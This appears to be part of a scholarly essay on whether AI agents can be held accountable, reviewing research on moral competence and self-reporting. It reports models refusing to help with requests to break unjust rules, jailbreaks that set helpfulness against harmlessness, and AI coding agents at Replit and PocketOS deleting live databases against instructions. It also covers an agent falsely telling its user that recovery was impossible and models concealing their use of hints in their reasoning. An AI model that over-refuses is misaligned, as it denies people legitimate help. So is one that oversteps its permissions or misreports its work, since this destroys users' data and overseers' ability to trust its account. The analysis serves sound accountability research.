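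Pattison and colleagues sorted these rules into four families: rules made by a body with no authority to make them, indefensible rules, sound rules applied unfairly, and rules to which the user had a compelling reason for an exception. A control group contained fair and legitimate rules. They combined these families with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and housing associations, and had a language model write 1,290 requests. In each one, a user describes the situation and asks for help in doing what the rule forbids, so help with drafting a complaint would not be enough. Automated checks removed cases in which the injustice was debatable or the method, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse. Two people then reviewed 200 of the final cases, and each passed 98 per cent of them.

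Pattison and colleagues put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4, which is from one of those families, classified the replies without being told which model wrote them. It recorded whether each reply gave usable help, refused outright, or deflected with sympathy and alternatives that did not let the user do what she had asked. It also recorded whether the reply considered the reason to think the rule did not deserve obedience.

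The models helped with 24.6 per cent of requests to break bad rules and 4.2 per cent of requests to break good ones. They were somewhat sensitive to the difference, but they still declined most requests to break bad rules. The danger of the information explains only part of this. An automated check flagged 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, and the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the remaining cases.

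Models that helped more often were not always better at telling bad rules from good ones. xAI's Grok-4 helped people break bad rules in 58 per cent of cases, but it also helped them break good rules in a third of cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8 per cent of requests to break bad rules, and letting the full-size version reason first made almost no difference. Pattison and colleagues thought that the Gemini and Claude models did best, though no model both helped often with breaking bad rules and consistently refused to help break good ones. These companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

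In 56.5 per cent of the replies that gave no help with a bad rule, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience. Pattison and colleagues conclude that something consistently overrides the models' normative competence. The exact percentage is doubtful, because the judging model found this more readily than the human reviewers did. But in many replies, the models evidently discussed what was wrong with the rule and still refused to help.

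Models may have other reasons for refusing to help people get round bad rules. Someone who writes to a legal advice column gives only her side of the story, and a careful adviser might sympathise with her and still not explain how to get round her landlord's rule. A model cannot check the story either. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a model should also put the company's limits before its own view of what would be best. A model that recognises a bad rule and still declines might therefore be following a further rule about when to act on its own judgment. The judging model classified about 70 per cent of the unhelpful replies as citing some separate harm, such as physical danger. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, but some of these refusals probably did have a better basis than respect for the rule.

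One could test whether caution about one-sided stories explains the refusals by varying how much evidence the user provides. If models refused just as often when given the tenancy agreement and a court ruling against the landlord, caution would not be the explanation. A forum could also ask the model what would have changed its answer, and then supply it. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish a cautious model from one that refuses regardless of the evidence. How well models reason about morality in general is a separate question.

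### Norms that pull against each other

Besides refusing blindly when there is a good reason to help, models can be persuaded by bad reasons. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that many of the most effective ways of getting a model to misbehave exploit conflicts between the norms its developers have taught it. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Someone who wants a fraudulent email can set helpfulness against harmlessness by saying that he needs a realistic example to train his staff.

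Con artists use the same tactic on people. Millière thinks people are generally more resilient because they can stop, ask which norm matters more in the situation, and override their first response. He thinks language models cannot do this robustly. Post-training makes them respond safely to the kinds of request it covered, but it leaves them with what he calls shallow behavioural dispositions and no general way to resolve conflicts between norms. He adds that models trained to reason before answering still have this problem, and that their reasoning may create new weaknesses.

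If he is right, many language models resemble the conflict agent, and its compliance rate of 99.9 per cent is even less reassuring than it looked. The rate was so high because conflicts were rare. A supplier who discovered the pattern could make the agent go over the limit at will by mentioning essential first-aid supplies in every offer. Nobody can do this to the random agent, because nothing in an order affects whether it lapses.

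Millière defines alignment purely in terms of behaviour so that he need not say whether a model could have moral values. His argument should therefore trouble people who care only about compliance, because a system may need to deliberate about norms to comply when others are trying to make it fail.

Millière's argument is more convincing about the weakness than about its cause. Successful attacks show that models often resolve conflicts badly, but people who can deliberate also fall for fraud, and a model might have some capacity to deliberate that training has made unreliable. Models have also changed considerably since 2025. The results of *Blind Refusal* lend Millière some support. If models resist good reasons in one kind of request and yield to bad ones in another, their behavior may depend more on how a request looks than on the reasons in it. But the two sets of evidence involve different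 models and requests, so this is only a suggestion.

### Commitment instead of conformity

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes looking for commitment to norms rather than a good record. He argues that AI systems can be accountable if their commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, whether those norms are ethical, rational or merely conventional. He thinks a system has such a commitment if and only if it has what he calls a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal, which is roughly the ability to keep performing as well as its resources allow by making appropriate changes to how it works.

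Fleig-Goldstein offers conditions for commitment that experiments could check, unlike many of the philosophers who deny that machines can commit themselves to anything. Suppose the purchasing agent loses access to its calculator, or a supplier starts quoting prices without tax. An agent that merely conforms may continue as before and exceed the $500 limit. An agent committed to the limit would notice that its usual method no longer keeps it under $500 and would change the method, perhaps by leaving a margin or checking the invoice. If accountability requires this sort of commitment, then conformity is the wrong thing to measure, because both agents might have had perfect records before the change.

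The owner would learn a lot from a test like this, but it may not detect a commitment to a norm. Leighton and others take such a commitment to mean accepting that one may be criticised for breaking the norm. An agent trying to hide its overspending could adapt its methods just as well. The ability to adapt shows that a system is pursuing a goal in earnest, but the owner would still need to find out whether that goal is to respect the limit or only to appear to.

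### When a good record is all anyone needs

For many tasks these worries are out of proportion to the risk. Suppose the agent places 40 orders a month, one order in a thousand is over the limit, and the owner checks every order and spots 95 per cent of those over the limit. One bad order in 20,000 will get through, or about one every 40 years. This holds whether the agent's lapses are random or happen when rules conflict, as long as the owner is equally good at spotting both kinds. An agent that has only learned what gets punished, which is what Hadfield and colleagues mean by normative competence, would be good enough for such a task.

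This works because an order for $740 is clearly over the limit. It works less well when a breach doesn't show in the result, such as when an agent chooses a supplier that has bribed it and pays a normal price. It also depends on a reviewer who keeps reading the orders. An owner who has approved 500 faultless orders may well approve the next one without reading it, and no one can read every order if the agent places thousands a day.

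Understanding a policy doesn't guarantee compliance either. Some employees who know exactly why their firm limits expenses still pad their claims. An honest employee may break a limit because she understands its purpose and thinks spending more would serve it better in this case. She may be right, but an employer who wants no surprises could reasonably prefer someone who never considers making an exception. A developer might make the same choice for a system that dispenses medicines, where a well-argued exception could kill someone, and accept that the system will sometimes apply a rule where it makes no sense.

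In such cases, a user doesn't need the system to be accountable, just as a cook doesn't need a kitchen scale to be accountable. If the scale reads 20 grams too high, the cook can adjust or replace it without needing it to justify the reading. The purchasing agent is like the scale as long as somebody else has decided what counts as a correct order. Once the owner asks it to decide what the office needs, the owner also has to evaluate its choices, and a record of totals under $500 doesn't show whether those choices were good.

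## Whether language models understand norms

A business owner who lets an AI agent decide what the office needs will want it to understand the purpose of the firm's rules. Whether any language model can do that is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it by testing models on thousands of invented moral cases. Models do impressively on some of these tests and badly on others. But the tests measure different things, and hardly any were designed to check the conditions that philosophers set for accountability.

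### What would count as evidence

A language model can answer a moral question well without moral understanding. In the *Nature* article *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They use the term *facsimile problem* for the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

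An ordinary ethics exam is a poor test of whether a language model understands norms. Models have trained on the famous dilemmas and decades of commentary about them, so a model that answers well may only be repeating what it has read. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes alternatives proposed by a group that includes the philosopher Joshua May. The group proposes that testers write cases no model has seen, such as one that involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also ask each question in several forms, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of picking from a list. Finally, they should change one detail at a time to check that a model's verdict changes only when the detail is morally relevant. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, for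 example, but not if you are hiding a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

Many tests that claim to be about norms are really about values. In the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure whether a model's answers match people's moral values, and few measure whether it can apply a principle. A model might predict exactly what share of the population would condemn an act without being able to derive that verdict from a principle. Or it might reason correctly from a principle that most people reject. A questionnaire may show that a model's answers give great weight to harm, but utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm and still disagree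 about whether one may use a person merely as a means to prevent more of it. To hold an agent to a norm, one needs to know what the agent thinks the norm forbids.

A model that can work out what norms require may still not act on them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act as those reasons require. A person can have either without the other. She may know what she ought to do but not feel like doing it, or be hopeless at moral argument but reliably treat people well. In *Blind Refusal*, models often discussed what was wrong with a rule and still refused to help anyone break it, which may be analytical competence without practical competence. Lazar also distinguishes *local* competence, reasoning well about one case, from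 *global* competence, reasoning coherently across many cases.

Lazar's laboratory, MINT, ran several of the tests described below, and some of the results favour the models while others don't. Its research plan, *Alignment is normative competence in action*, admits that incompetence is easier to show than competence. A model that changes its verdict because the day of the week has changed was not following the relevant reasons in that case, but one that keeps its verdict may have been following them or may have learned an answer that happens to be stable. Looking at the model's stated reasons helps only if somebody checks that they support the verdict. Kierans and colleagues report that *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that earlier evaluations generally didn't check this.

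### Noticing what matters in a case

An agent must notice the fact that provides a moral reason before it can respond to that reason, and language models' results are most favourable at this step. An early study, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), used only twelve cases. Lazar reports that human judges liked the models' analyses at least as much as those written by people, but that the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases.

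In July 2026 some of the same researchers published a much larger test, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 devised themes about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and their opposites. GPT-5.4 turned these into 4,532 short cases set in personal life, at work, in public institutions or among outsiders, and the researchers selected 1,000. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding noise, which was an emotional story about something else, extra details that made no moral difference, or an unrelated chat. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

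A separate program compared the lists, without anyone grading them. It converted them into vectors, rows of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings, and compared each feature in one list with its closest match in the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a model's clean and noisy lists was between 0.80 and 0.86. To see what a bad score looks like, Kilov and colleagues compared each model's lists for pairs of unrelated cases, and got averages between 0.57 and 0.69. Scores for a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about that level under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect failure.

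Lazar concludes that the models can identify what matters despite the noise. That is a reasonable reading, but the measure could miss an important kind of mistake. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, but omits the decisive one when a distracting story about a picnic is added. If the other nine match at 0.88 and the omitted feature's nearest match is 0.6, the average is still high, at 0.85. In most of the comparisons, noise did change the number of features that models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mainly dividing up the same content differently, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out a change in substance.

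They also point out that a model which produced the same platitudes every time would look perfectly stable. The comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be nearly identical too, and the eight models' lists were not. Whether the models listed the right features is a separate question, for which Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with human answers to clean cases. Although the cases are new, a language model wrote them from a standard list of moral themes, so they may be more familiar than the ones Haas and colleagues want.

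### Listing considerations and using them

A model that notices the relevant facts still has to turn them into an argument. MoReBench is the most ambitious test of this. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a *rubric*, a weighted list of the points that a good analysis should cover. Lazar puts the best models' scores at around 60 to 70 per cent, which seems mediocre.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything an analysis ought to cover, while the models each wrote a single analysis, which wouldn't be expected to include every relevant point. So Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. They then used MoReBench's automated judge to measure how much of each philosopher's rubric also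 appeared in the model's.

| Model | Score of the model's own analysis | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The last four models are small and much less capable, yet their rubrics cover nearly as much as those of the first three. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. The coverage may equally be due to length, since a long enough rubric can easily cover most of someone else's. In a further comparison of eleven models, the models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, while the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked, even though Zhu and Lazar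 had picked the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add. Some of the models' extra points may be insights, and others padding. To judge whether 89 per cent is impressive, we would need to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would cover.

Another of Zhu and Lazar's findings seems to me better evidence, because it concerns the models' analyses rather than their lists. MoReBench requires the points in a rubric to be general, but 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubrics broke this requirement. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the rubrics to comply, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, so the original scores had considerably understated how well the models could reason.

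The difference between the two columns still matters. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, while writing an analysis shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a sound argument. Kierans and colleagues similarly distinguish mentioning a consideration from using it. If someone asked the purchasing agent what was relevant to its $740 order, it would surely mention the spending limit, along with the discount and the shortage of paper. The owner's complaint is that the limit should have been decisive.

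All of these tests also use situations that somebody has already summarized in a few paragraphs. As Lazar says, whoever summarizes a real decision in under 500 words has already done most of the noticing of what matters. A deployed agent gets a long log in which the one fact that matters may take up half a line, for example that a regular customer has become confused about what she is buying. Lazar's laboratory has started testing models on first-person video, where most of what the camera records is irrelevant, but it does not yet have human results to compare with the models' results.

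### Why two studies of distractors disagree

Five months before the 1,000-case test, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that irrelevant material has a large effect on models. Their idea came from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute these findings. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, each pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before standard moral questions.

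In one experiment, Shaw and colleagues had a language model choose between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. They measured how much of the probability the model gave to the two answers went to the rule-following one. An unpleasant story, for example about a foul smell, usually lowered that share. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average drop was more than 30 per cent in cases where the right answer was obvious.

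Kilov and colleagues used the same stories and concluded that the stories made little difference. But the two groups tested different models under different conditions. Shaw and colleagues tested three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B) and GPT-4.1, for which many of the effects were too slight to distinguish from chance. In their rule-following experiment, the models had to answer within three tokens, which leaves no room to reason, while Kilov and colleagues set their models to reason at length.

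The groups also measured different things. Kilov and colleagues asked models which facts matter, while Shaw and colleagues asked them which action to take. A model could list the same facts after reading about a foul smell and still become less likely to help. Both results would then be right, and the model would have a gap between identifying relevant facts and acting on them. Model size probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-4.1 was steadier than the small models in one study and the smallest model was the least steady in the other. Giving the choices from the February study to the models from the July study, with reasoning on and off, would test this.

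Being open to such influences doesn't by itself make someone unaccountable. If the cinnamon-roll experiments are sound, smells affect how most people behave, and we don't excuse them for it. There would be more reason to doubt the accountability of an agent that became much less likely to help an injured person because it had read about rotting food.

### The same dilemma in different words

Unlike the tests so far, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gives models something to do. It puts nine leading models in charge of simulated jobs, each of which ends with the model choosing whether to take an action.

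In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, a technical-support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the price. In the third, a customer of a financial company wants a straight answer about how it uses her data, and the agent's instructions are to send people a link. Libert and colleagues regard both options as defensible in each scenario, so they did not mark the models on which they chose. They checked four things:

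- **Verdict stability.** Rewording the scenario should not change the decision.
- **Monotonicity.** If the stakes rise step by step and nothing else changes, the agent may switch from one decision to the other, but it should not switch back and forth.
- **Decisiveness.** In the same situation, the agent should not act about half the time and hold back the other half.
- **Pareto viability.** If everyone affected prefers one option and everyone with authority permits it, the agent should take it.

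Each scenario came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness. In the leak scenario, the levels ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Libert and colleagues ran every combination 100 times so they could subtract the variation due to chance. They also ran versions that had a clear answer, for a total of 10,500 runs per model.

No model met the conditions across all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the worst case, rewording a scenario without changing its seriousness changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the model acted almost every time under one wording and almost never under another. Its behavior was consistent under each wording, but the wording determined whether it acted. The conflict agent described earlier also had a hidden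 trigger, but that trigger was at least a clash between two rules, which could justify an exception.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that one can align with human values. Three scenarios are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. When two options are equally defensible, a smaller change can tip the decision, and people in close cases are also influenced by how a question is worded. Whether a rewording keeps everything relevant is also a matter of judgment, since "should wait for approval" and "must not act without approval" are not equally strict. Even with these caveats, a swing of 99 points doesn't look like the behaviour of an agent guided by the facts of the leak. Such a swing would mean that an owner who has seen an agent's decision about one order can't reliably predict what it would do if someone else had worded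 the same instructions.

### Preferences that do not fit together

Suppose the purchasing agent would rather buy from a supplier that treats its staff decently than save $20, but would rather save $20 than buy from a supplier that treats its staff even better. Each choice might be acceptable on its own, but together they leave the owner with no idea what the agent cares about. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models for such inconsistencies.

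The test used 100 statements from an earlier study that had credited large models with coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Against the same unrelated statement, a coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The main score, *strict monotonicity*, is the percentage of seven-step sequences that never dip, so higher is better. If a model picks the fourth version in 12 of 20 trials and the fifth in 11, that single dip makes the whole sequence count as incoherent.

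The scores ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent, with an average of 59.5. The models were not confused about which versions were better, since they agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly. They failed to carry that order over to other comparisons. Ajavi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
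|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Bigger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60 per cent. Ajavi and colleagues emphasise that reasoning helps. It clearly helped the GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 got worse with reasoning on.

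However, a high score is not always a good sign, because a flat sequence has no dips. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its preferences changed notably little between versions in a sequence, and it had the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable trend (58 per cent with reasoning on). This may be reasonable, since someone who would always put saving a species above a tax cut has no reason to change that preference as the species becomes more valuable. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would get the same score, so strict monotonicity can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

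The lowest score also needs careful interpretation. It belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no post-training. Lazar compares it with the 70 to 80 per cent scored by the best finished models. He suspects that a base model contains a jumble of possible characters and that post-training brings out one of them. His hypothesis, not yet tested, is that this character is coherent only on subjects close to its training. Models were in fact most coherent about life and species and least coherent about religion and personal freedom. But the base model's preferences followed a rising curve about as closely as any other model's. Ajavi and colleagues calculated the base model's preferences from probabilities instead of counting choices, and this method probably picked up dips too small to appear in 20 trials.

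Lazar does not claim that these forced choices predict what a model will do at work. He also grants that people are rarely coherent, and says that accountability institutions and pressure from other people limit our inconsistencies. If he is right, people's coherence is partly a result of being held to account, so it would be odd to make coherence a requirement for accountability.

### What success would show about accountability

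Wallace's accountable agent has two powers: she can grasp and apply moral reasons, and she can govern her conduct by them. Success with written cases is now fairly good evidence that language models have the first power. The leading models can pick out the relevant facts in cluttered cases, say why they matter and build a passable argument from them. Someone could still suspect that the models only imitate this power, but the imitation would have to extend to a thousand new cases and survive most of the noise added to them. It then becomes harder to say what the imitation lacks.

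The same tests do not measure the second power. Kilov and colleagues warn that their results concern only analytical competence, not how models behave in practice. The agent scenarios do bear on the second power, and their results are discouraging, but they are not quite the right test because neither option was wrong. To find out whether a model lacks this power, testers would first ask it what an agent ought to do in some situation, then put it to work in that situation under pressure to do otherwise, such as from an impatient customer or a target it is about to miss. If it regularly did what it had called wrong, however the testers worded the case, it would resemble a person with a severe compulsion. Occasional lapses would prove little, because Wallace requires only that an agent have the power, not that it always use it perfectly.

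Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires much less of an agent's ability to act on reasons, so an agent that stops the leak under some wordings might meet that requirement. But the theory also requires the agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and a model that prefers the better supplier over the $20 but the $20 over the best supplier doesn't obviously do that.

Darwall's condition, that an agent recognise other people's authority to make claims on it, is almost untested. In the written cases, nobody makes a claim on the model. It comments on what other people owe one another, which an observer with no obligations could do equally well. The agent scenarios come closer to testing the condition, since in some versions a manager gives permission to stop the leak. But in those versions everyone also wants the same outcome, so the results do not show whether the model responded to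 the permission or to the agreement.

A better test would keep the consequences fixed and change only who waives a claim. In one run, the owner tells the purchasing agent to ignore the $500 limit for today. In another, the supplier does. The prices, the discount and the need for paper are the same. An agent that went over the limit only when the owner waived it would be responding to whose limit it was, and not just to the good or harm the spending would do. It might still have learned only a rule about whose messages to follow. Testing it on unfamiliar arrangements could make that explanation less likely. For example, two partners could set a limit jointly and only one of them waive it, and the agent could be asked what each partner could now complain about. Good answers would show that the agent knows how claims work, but to meet Darwall's condition fully it would also have to treat such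 claims as binding on itself.

### What the tests cannot settle

This sort of evidence can test some of the claims made by those who think AI systems lack the necessary understanding. Véliz says that programmers can only give a machine crude stand-ins for moral reasons. Models' ability to identify what matters in a thousand varied cases is strong evidence that this does not describe current systems. Semler's claim that existing systems have little moral competence is also empirical, and the favourable results are a reason to reconsider it. Leighton's view that models do not reconcile their conflicting judgments fits the evidence better, since it roughly predicts the unfavourable results. Researchers could test Sarma's prediction that a trained model will cross any boundary for a large enough gain by raising the gain step by step, as Libert and colleagues do with the seriousness of the leak.

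Other claims do not depend on test results. If moral understanding requires having felt something, a perfect score would not show that a model has it. Nor would it refute Keshet's view that a model's states mean nothing to the model itself, or Fenoglio's view that commitment depends on a speaker's social position. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that better performance may make matters worse, because people readily read understanding into fluent text, and longer consistency will make this easier without showing that they are right.

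Poor scores don't support these claims either, because people with muddled and changeable moral opinions still feel guilt, mean what they say and hold positions of trust. Someone who thinks that machines cannot be accountable because they feel nothing should therefore not treat a model's contradictions about religion as evidence, and would have to hold the same view of a later model that was consistent.

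## Whether an AI system can give a true account of its conduct

A model that reasons well about other people's duties may still be wrong about what it did and why. The firm's owner needs the purchasing agent to describe its own conduct accurately more than to have sound views on moral dilemmas, because the owner has little to go on except the agent's explanation. If the discount had nothing to do with why the agent spent $740, the owner will learn nothing about how it will handle the next order by arguing with it about discounts.

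### Causes, justifications and operative reasons

When the owner asks "why?", several kinds of answer can be true at once. A *causal explanation* gives only the cause, such as the software's failure to add up the total. A *justification* gives reasons for the order, whether or not they influenced it. A report of the *operative reason* gives what the agent treated as a reason for the order when placing it.

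A justification composed after an act can be sound and still misreport the reason for it. Suppose a manager hires his cousin and tells the board that she has ten years' experience. She does, and it is a good reason to hire her, but he would have hired her without it. His justification is good enough if the board only has to decide whether she can stay. If the board has to decide whether he should make the next appointment, it needs to know why he actually chose her. Similarly, the good price justifies keeping the paper, whatever led the agent to buy it, but it doesn't justify giving the agent back the card. Answerability concerns the agent's own reasons, so it requires a report of the reason the agent acted on.

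A developer can check such a report by experiment. Suppose it runs the task 200 times with the discount and 200 times without. If the agent goes over the limit in 90 per cent of the first set and 88 per cent of the second, its message about the discount was probably made up. If the second figure is 5 per cent, the discount mattered. The test can miss a real reason when an agent has two that are each enough on their own, because removing one changes nothing. Something can also influence an agent without being a reason for its action. For example, a story about a foul smell made small models less likely to choose to help an accident victim.

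### People make up reasons too

People also misreport their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) mentions that people can even fail to notice when someone has swapped what they chose for something else. Accountability therefore can't strictly require accurate self-knowledge, or hardly anyone could be accountable.

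People's accounts of their conduct can be corrected even when they are not good at introspection, because the corrections come largely from outside them. The manager's emails may show that he promised his cousin the job in March, or a colleague may remember a better candidate. If he says that experience decided the hire, the board can ask why he turned down someone with fifteen years of it, and can expect him to go by experience next time. People who work with him for long enough also learn how far to trust his explanations.

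Some of these checks work better on an AI agent than on a manager, since software can log every command it runs. Others work worse, because a new conversation may contain no record of the reason the agent gave in the last one, and by next month the vendor may have replaced the underlying model, so what the owner learned about the agent's honesty no longer applies.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he announced that it had deleted his live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the data were real, though the app was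 only a demonstration.

Most of what the public knows about the conversation comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The main claims in the agent's account fare very differently when set against the other evidence:

| What the agent told Lemkin | What the other evidence supports |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database without permission, during a freeze on changes | True as to the deletion, which Replit's chief executive confirmed; the freeze and the missing permission rest on Lemkin's posts |
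| It ran the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty | Unverified |
| It had destroyed "months of work" | Apparently exaggerated; heise online puts the loss at about 100 hours |
| He could not restore the data, and there were no backups | False |

The last claim did the most harm. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, which says the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, said that rollbacks cover database changes. On 23 July, after the agent's error had been corrected, Hackaday (2025) still reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

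Only the remark about panic offers a reason why the agent ran the command, and it is puzzling. If the database already appeared empty, either the agent misread it or something had emptied it earlier, and the explanation doesn't settle which. A log might show that a query returned nothing just before the command ran, which would support a causal explanation. But "panicked" is also the word a frightened employee would use, and a model trained on human writing could produce it without anything like panic having occurred.

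According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The question contained nearly everything in the agent's confession, so the agent could have agreed without knowing what had happened.

The exchange partly met the first of Schillemans's three phases. Lemkin learned what the agent had done and which command it had used, but the agent gave him false information on the most urgent question, whether he could get his data back. The debating phase was mostly missing. The agent answered his further questions, but it agreed with every accusation and did not defend its actions. Lemkin, for his part, did not at first dispute what it said about recovery. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like that.

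Lemkin reached a judgment, as the third phase requires, but the consequences fell on the company. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as SFist (2025) reports, offered a refund. Replit also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. The agent behaved much as before. On 20 July, after the agent's admissions, Lemkin reported that it had broken another freeze.

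### A confession to the wrong rule

A similar case followed on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Some of the firms' customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms could find no record of their rentals. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data.

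The agent told the founder, Jer Crane, that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, and that it had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's version of events relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Some of it can be checked easily, since a log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, and Crane says the rules it recited match its written instructions. But nobody can check in the same way whether the agent actually made the guess it reported.

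One of those rules, as quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a store of code and its past versions. The agent had deleted the database through a request to Railway, not through git, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what it had done. An employee in its position might have pointed this out, and Crane would have learned that his instructions had a gap. An agent that says it broke every rule is less informative than one that distinguishes the rules it broke from those it didn't.

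### What models leave out of their reasoning

These are single incidents with incomplete records. Researchers have also studied the problem under controlled conditions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it. The researchers then check whether its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledges the hint.

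Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models in this way. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The Anthropic paper's finding about training is more relevant to accountability. Models rewarded for exploiting hints did so more often but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding a system only for its results evidently does little to make it say how it got them.

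Young ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate. The models acknowledged the hint most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4 per cent), and least often when it was presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent).

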